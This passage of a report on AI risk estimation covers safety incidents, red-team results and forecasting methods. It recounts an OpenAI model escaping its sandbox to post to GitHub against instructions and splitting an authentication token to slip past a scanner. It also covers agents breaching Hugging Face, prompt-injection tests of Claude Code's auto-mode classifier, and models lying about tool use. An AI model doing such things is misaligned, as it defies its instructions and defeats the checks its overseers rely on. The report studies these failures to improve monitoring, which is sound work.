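An alarm doesn't show why attempts have risen. More attackers may be writing in, the agent may have become easier to fool, or a new detector may be recognising more attempts. Separate charts for the number of planted messages and the share that the agent acts on would help distinguish these causes. The company could also chart near misses, such as emails that got past the filter before the reviewer stopped them, but these are rarer, so they give slower warnings.

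Regular tests can detect a change in the agent much faster. Suppose the company sends 100 planted messages to a sandboxed copy of the agent every week, each with an 8% chance of success, and investigates if 16 or more succeed. The tests would raise a false alarm about once every three years and would take about two weeks on average to detect a doubling of the success rate. They would not detect a change in the attackers, because the messages come from the company.

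### From incident to test to safeguard

After an incident, a company can pause use of a model as well as revise its risk estimates. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused and then restored internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model had behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

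In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions told participants to post to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, so an attempt rate estimated from tests on them would have been too low for this one.

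In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A miss rate measured on agents that stop when blocked would be far too low for a model that does this.

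OpenAI paused access, which set exposure to zero, and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because forgetting them had contributed to the failures. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, alerts the user and can pause the session. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

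The account gives no counts of replays, catches or runs, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a miss rate or an upper bound from it. The replays also didn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before taking effect. A risk model should therefore count it as a near miss.

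The improved safeguards protected only the settings where OpenAI had installed them, and the attack on Hugging Face that same month came from a separate test environment.

### Passing the tests without becoming safer

A system tuned on tests built from its own incidents may learn to pass only those tests. Suppose the support agent leaks data because of a message disguised as a delivery notice. The company writes 60 variations on the message and adjusts the agent until it ignores all of them. The attempt rate on these tests is zero, but the agent may still follow a message disguised as an invoice.

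The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the tuning. The company should hold back whole incidents, because variations on one message are so alike that tuning on some will improve the results on the rest. Suppose it tunes the agent on tests from seven of ten incidents. If the attempt rate falls from 20% to 1% on those seven but only to 12% on the other three, the risk model should use 12%. The drawback is that the agent can't learn from the three incidents held back.

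Held-out tests also become less reliable as a company reuses them to choose between fixes. Suppose the company tries 20 different fixes, none of which lowers the true rate below 12%, and keeps the one that does best on 50 held-out tests. By luck alone, the best fix would typically fail only about 2 of the 50, or 4%. The company would need fresh tests to get an unbiased estimate for the fix it chose.

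OpenAI found that improving on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence against the worry. Training the model to remember instructions is also more likely to help in new situations than training it not to post to GitHub. But OpenAI published no figures for its finding, and its account doesn't mention held-out tests.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards in place. The monitoring system alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. However, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in response to that attack, so a new incident in September is stronger evidence. A model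 in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. This is only one success, and any similar escapes that the system missed might not be known.

Tests that keep changing are harder to overfit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research systems. Unlike a fixed set of incident tests, these attacks can change as the models improve.

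Training on incidents can also make later misbehaviour harder to detect. The model that split the token stated its purpose openly, which made it easier to catch. If training stops a model from stating such purposes but not from acting on them, the measured attempt rate will fall while the miss rate rises. OpenAI now tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

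### What should trigger a revision

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act, sets out when they should revise their risk assessments. The triggers in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code cover most of the changes discussed here:

- The model's abilities or tendencies change, or it gains access to more tools.
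- People use the model differently or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss occurs, including one that involves a similar model.
- Safeguards become less effective.
- New developments cast doubt on whether earlier tests reflect real use.

If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their whole safety framework at least every twelve months. These deadlines matter because gradual changes in use may never otherwise trigger a revision. However, the code requires most revisions only when a change is "material", and it sets no numerical threshold for that.

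*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most were vague about how often to repeat evaluations, with seven scoring 10% or less on this criterion. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying both a time interval and an amount of additional computing. Naver scored 90% for re-evaluating every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

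The frameworks covered changes outside the model even less thoroughly. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring external risks, such as the growing abilities of attackers. Six scored 10% or less on checking whether safeguards still work, and none scored above 43%. Ten also had little or no process for adding newly discovered risks to their risk models. In terms of a decomposed risk model, many developers had committed at most to re-estimating the attempt rate, so exposure and the miss rate could change without anyone updating the estimates.

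Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a developer may do more or less than its framework requires. Frameworks also change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

The code also requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a risk would no longer hold. The support agent's company isn't a model developer and has no such duty, but it could easily do the same. It could report its figure of 3.2 leaks per million runs with a note that the figure expires after six months, or earlier if the model or the mail filter changes, the agent gains a tool that can send data outside the company, or the running sum of attempts reaches 2.

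## Have such updates made real estimates more accurate?

The support agent's company can update its factors after every red-team exercise and every month of logs, but the new figures are better only if they predict later events more accurately than the old ones. To check this, the company has to record its forecasts and compare them with what happens. Few organisations have published such comparisons for AI systems, and the published ones cover single factors or simple rates.

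### Scoring a forecast

The simplest check compares a predicted count with an observed one. A reliability diagram does this for forecasts that differ from case to case. The company groups its runs by predicted probability and plots the share of each group that ended in harm. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. With rare events, each point is very uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a 1.6% chance of a leak in each of 200 runs with planted messages. The expected number of leaks is 3.2, but chance alone could easily produce anywhere from zero to seven, which would put the point between 0% and 3.5%.

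Two common scores reduce the comparison to a single number, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are "proper" scores, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

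The table shows scores for four forecasts on a million runs with 10 incidents, a rate of 1 in 100,000. Each forecaster uses a single probability for all runs.

| Forecast for every run | Squared errors, added up | Logarithmic scores, added up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("no incident") | 10.0000 | Infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.99998 | 139 |
| 1 in 100,000 (correct) | 9.9999 | 125 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.0080 | 192 |

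If incidents occur in 1 in 100,000 runs, always forecasting zero risk earns almost the same Brier score as the correct forecast. It scores slightly better than a forecast of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high but would at least have warned the company.

The logarithmic score heavily penalises a forecast of "no incident", but only once an incident happens. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 runs will produce no incidents, and in that case the lowest forecast gets the best score. Neither score can detect overconfidence about a harm that hasn't occurred.

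The company can only test its forecasts reliably by collecting more events. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate is double the forecast, with a false-alarm risk of about 5%, it needs a period in which it expects about nine events. That takes nearly three years for leaks, at 3.2 a year, and about seven months for attempts, at 16 a year. The company can therefore check the attempt rate and exposure long before it can check the whole estimate.

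Backtesting is faster because the outcomes are already recorded. The company gives the model only the data available at some earlier date, uses it to forecast the following months, and compares the forecast with the records. But whoever builds the model usually knows how those months turned out, and may choose settings that happen to fit them.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

The fullest public record for a single safeguard is for auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the command instead. The classifier is a language model with rules about what to block.

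Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the first error rates in March 2026. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. These rates partly reflect the choice to use two stages. The quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls. The slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags, which removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

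The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but also the least certain. It is based on about 9 misses in 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, which excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may well miss a larger share of those.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) on 253 actions from 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' real sessions. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the gap in miss rates to this difference in workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. To estimate its own miss rate, a company would need to know how often its tasks are ambiguous in this way. If a fifth of its dangerous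 actions came from such tasks and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, its miss rate would be about 30%.

### The evidence from August

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presented a second round of evidence, a week before auto mode became the default on several plans. The largest study used 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). From these totals and the published head-to-head counts, we can calculate how many commands were stopped by both, only the testers, only auto mode, or neither.

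| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5.2% of those it allowed. Adding a tester's review after auto mode would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The support agent's company assumes that its reviewer stops half of the harmful emails that get past the filter. If the reviewer stopped only 5.2% of them, the company should expect about 6.1 leaks a year instead of 3.2. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a short test could underestimate a reviewer's miss rate over a full working day.

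The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own code, since they had nothing at stake. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only 20, and auto mode always missed two of them, the miss rate would be about 10%, but it would be based on 20 cases rather than 1,053. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

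The production evidence covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions. If the pipeline had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have given their agents different work. Its users have changed since. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*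 (2026).

Two outside companies also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Across all attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had not had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

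Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. For each model, the rule of three puts an upper bound on the attack success rate of 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result. The test also provides little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with the permission checks off. That is about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, too few to show a clear reduction. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, so attacks adapted to the newer models might succeed more often.

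### A changed system or a changed measure

The published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. Only one of the differences between them clearly reflects a change in the system.

| Date | Test material | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| April 2026 | 253 actions from ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |
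| August 2026 | 1,053 prompts with clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, before the changes | 12% |
| August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% |

The fall from 12% to 7% came from an improvement in the classifier, because Apollo tested both versions on the same material. The held-out attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic just taught the classifier to recognise examples it had seen.

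The fall from 17% to 11% doesn't establish progress either, because the two tests measured different things. The commands in the testers' study were clearly dangerous, while many of the 52 overeager actions looked like a reasonable way to do what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined in March, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. The system also changed between March and August, with new rules on sharing data and a check for uncommitted work before destructive commands. Running the August version on the original 52 actions would show how much of the difference came from these changes, but the August evidence doesn't include that test.

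The case shows that red-team results can improve a safeguard, but not that they improved a risk forecast, because nobody predicted how many dangerous actions auto mode would miss in use and then counted the misses. Anthropic warns against using the 7% figure as a miss rate for real traffic.

### Forecasts that OpenAI could check

OpenAI has published forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave, along with the rates it measured after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, build on a December 2025 post about evaluations made from production conversations. They take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A grader model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools.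 The forecast for each kind is the share of responses that show it.

In a decomposed model, this estimates exposure and the attempt rate together, because the new model responds to old conversations that contain situations in their real proportions. Models also seem to have trouble recognising these conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all conventional tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

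The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release, and with forecasts from two simpler methods. One assumes that the rate will be the same as for the previous model. The other starts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows some of the results per 100,000 responses.

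| Misbehaviour | Measured after release | Previous model's rate | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 267.7 | None | 127.2 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 65.0 | None | 198.2 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 11.0 | None | 1.7 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
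| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average logarithmic score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The result for large changes is limited evidence for the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and a developer can't tell beforehand which ones they will be. Stronger evidence is that the simulation got the direction of large changes right in 84% of cases across three releases.

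The average score also depends mostly on the common faults. The simulation lost about as much in forecasting fabricated facts as it gained in forecasting lies about tools, and each of these differences affected the average roughly seventy times as much as its advantage on extremism. A company that cares most about a rare harm should look at the forecast for that harm, because even a badly wrong forecast would hardly change the average.

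The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. To remove any effect of changes in users, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations in the simulation, and the large errors remained. They estimate that without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

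The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the data for the simpler methods. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely in advance, did not significantly outperform either of the simpler methods. The final forecasts beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory because of the late corrections.

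### Recalibrating adversarial tests

The forecasts from challenging prompts come closest to a direct test of using telemetry to recalibrate red-team results. Williams and colleagues had both the test failure rate x and the production rate q for three earlier models. For each category, they fitted a straight line between the logarithms:

ln q = α ln x + β

The formula, a line fitted to three earlier models, then converts GPT-5.4's test results into an estimated failure rate in use. A failure rate of 10% on selected prompts might correspond to 20 cases per 100,000 in use, and the line allows for this difference. But only three models determine its slope and intercept, so a single unusual release could tilt it badly.

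For seven of the nine categories with such tests, the forecast was within a factor of about two of the measured rate, which is encouraging given how far apart the raw rates are. The other two forecasts failed badly, and both again show that a test with no failures is weak evidence of a low rate. On help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test prompts, and the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 when the measured rate was 11.4. On extremism, no model had ever failed the test, so the formula had almost no information to use.

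The previous model's rate was more accurate than the recalibrated forecast in five of the nine categories, and where it was less accurate, the difference was small. In this one comparison, recent telemetry alone did at least as well as test results recalibrated with older telemetry. Companies that have both should use the last measured rate as a baseline for judging their more elaborate estimate. A new product or tool has no measured rate yet, so test results may be all the company has.

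### From chats to agents

These forecasts cover single responses in ChatGPT, and the data excludes OpenAI's coding agents. Agents are harder to simulate because each tool call depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues tried simulating them with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. A language model simulated the tools, with access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

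When another model tried to tell the simulated runs from the real ones, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it made this mistake 11.6% of the time. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own agents' work in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The researchers also made forecasts for agents based on GPT-5.5 but published no post-release rates to compare them with.

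Outsiders without production data have a harder task. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A company estimating an agent's risks should therefore prefer its own logs to public data.

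The method can't measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages in its experiments. The support agent tries to send data to an attacker in about 1 run in 62,500 and leaks it in about 1 in 312,500, so a simulation of similar size could forecast its attempts but not its leaks. The company could observe more attempts with the same number of replays by replaying mainly the runs in which it had found planted messages. Replaying each of 200 such runs ten times should produce about 160 attempts, which gives a forecast of about 16 a year after dividing by ten. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample this way in future versions and correcting for the skew. This approach would still miss attempts caused by planted messages that the company had never recognised.

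They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. They can rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 conversation in 35,000. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and they assume their audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. Nobody has tested that assumption thoroughly. The main evidence for it is that the same kind of audit, applied afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release.

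### No test of a complete model

No published study appears to take a complete decomposed model of an agent's actions, update its factors over time and check whether its forecasts of harm improve. The work on auto mode measured miss rates and graded the severity of harm in flagged sessions, and the simulations forecast how often a model would misbehave. Neither combined frequency and severity into a forecast of harm.

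Jackson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI risk modelling in general after a workshop with 22 experts, who considered validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but the disasters that most concern AI risk modellers haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. Where incident data exists, as in cybersecurity, damage estimates differ so much between sources that backtesting is difficult.

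The workshop produced some partial substitutes. One is to vary each input and see how much the result changes, since errors matter less in inputs that hardly affect it. Another is to check whether the most important inputs rank the same when different experts supply the estimates. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a model that leaves out an entire attack path could pass both. Jackson and colleagues also want modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and their confidence in it, so they can see which assumptions a new finding undermines.

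Testing one part of a model at a time seems more promising. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of controlled experiments with the model's estimates before adding those results to the model. Data that has already gone into an estimate can't test it independently. The support agent's company could do this with every red-team exercise. Its current distribution for the attempt rate, Beta(25, 285), predicts about 8 successes in 100 new attacks, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 15. If 20 succeed, the company should find out whether the agent or the attacks have changed before averaging the new result with the old ones.

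A test of the whole model could work in the same way. The company would keep two versions, one frozen at the start of the year and one that it updates, and record the forecasts of both before each period begins. Suppose the frozen version predicts 16 attempts and 3.2 leaks for the coming year, while the updated one predicts 24 attempts and 4.8 leaks. If there are then 22 attempts and 4 leaks, the logarithmic score for a count gives the difference between the forecasts:

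Advantage of the updated version = observed count × ln(updated forecast / frozen forecast) − (updated forecast − frozen forecast)

For attempts, the log-likelihood ratio is 22 × ln 1.5 − 8, or 0.92, so the observed count was about 2.5 times as likely under the updated forecast as under the frozen one. For leaks, the ratio is 0.02, so the two forecasts fit the count almost equally well. If the updated forecast were exactly right, its advantage would take on average about 1.7 years of data on attempts to reach 20 to 1, or almost nine years of data on leaks.
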